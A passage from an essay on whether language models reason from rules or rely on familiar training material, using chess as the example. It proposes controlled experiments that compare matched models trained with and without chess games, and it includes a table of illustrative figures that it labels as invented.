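The contrast with people is also overstated. Chess experts rely on recognizing familiar groups of pieces, and nobody can reason well about a contract without knowing some law. But people do seem better than models at using a little knowledge in an unfamiliar setting. On the physical puzzles in DRE-Bench, for example, the models had all the knowledge they needed but still failed when the form of the problem was new.

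This suggests a more modest claim, that language models reason best when both the subject and the form of a problem resemble their training. The evidence from 2025 and early 2026 supports it fairly well. Astra's result suggests that the range of forms is growing quickly, for reasons that outsiders can't yet determine.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

Ideally, the familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task would be equally difficult. Pleiss and colleagues doubt that this is possible with chess positions, because unusual structure is what makes a position unfamiliar. They suggest partial remedies, such as using rare positions with the same amount of material and the same number of legal moves as familiar ones, letting models choose from a list of legal moves, and testing people on the same boards.

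Changing the game would solve part of the problem. Suppose a tester swaps the names of knights and bishops, so that the piece called a knight moves diagonally and starts where a bishop normally does. Every position in the new game has a counterpart in ordinary chess, with the same best move under another name. A player who works from the rules should find the two games about equally hard, but a player who repeats remembered openings will make mistakes. A model could still translate the position back into ordinary chess and recall the opening, so the tester would also have to check its working.

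A better test would control what the model learns. Two models of the same design and size could train on the same text, except that one model's text would include millions of chess games and the other's would have unrelated material in their place. Both texts would include the rules of chess. The tester would then give both models the same positions, with the same notation, harness and test-time compute. The percentages of good moves below are invented.

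| | Well-known openings | Random boards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with chess games | 90% | 40% |
| Trained without them | 55% | 35% |

The model that studied the games does 50 points worse on random boards than on openings. Testing only this model, as in the studies of commercial models, wouldn't show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. The other model, which had seen neither kind of position, does 20 points worse on random boards than on openings, so about 20 of the 50 points come from difficulty and about 30 from exposure. Studying ordinary games also improved play on random boards by 5 points, which is a direct measure of transfer.

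Giving the same two models more computation per question and comparing their gains could test the claim about knowledge. If reasoning depends on coverage of the subject, the extra computation should help the model that studied the games much more than the one that knows only the rules. If the gains are similar, the reasoning must work from the rules alone.

Outside researchers can run this experiment only on small models, because they can't alter the training text of commercial ones. Large models may behave differently. The laboratories that build commercial models could run it on models of intermediate size, since they control both the text and the training.
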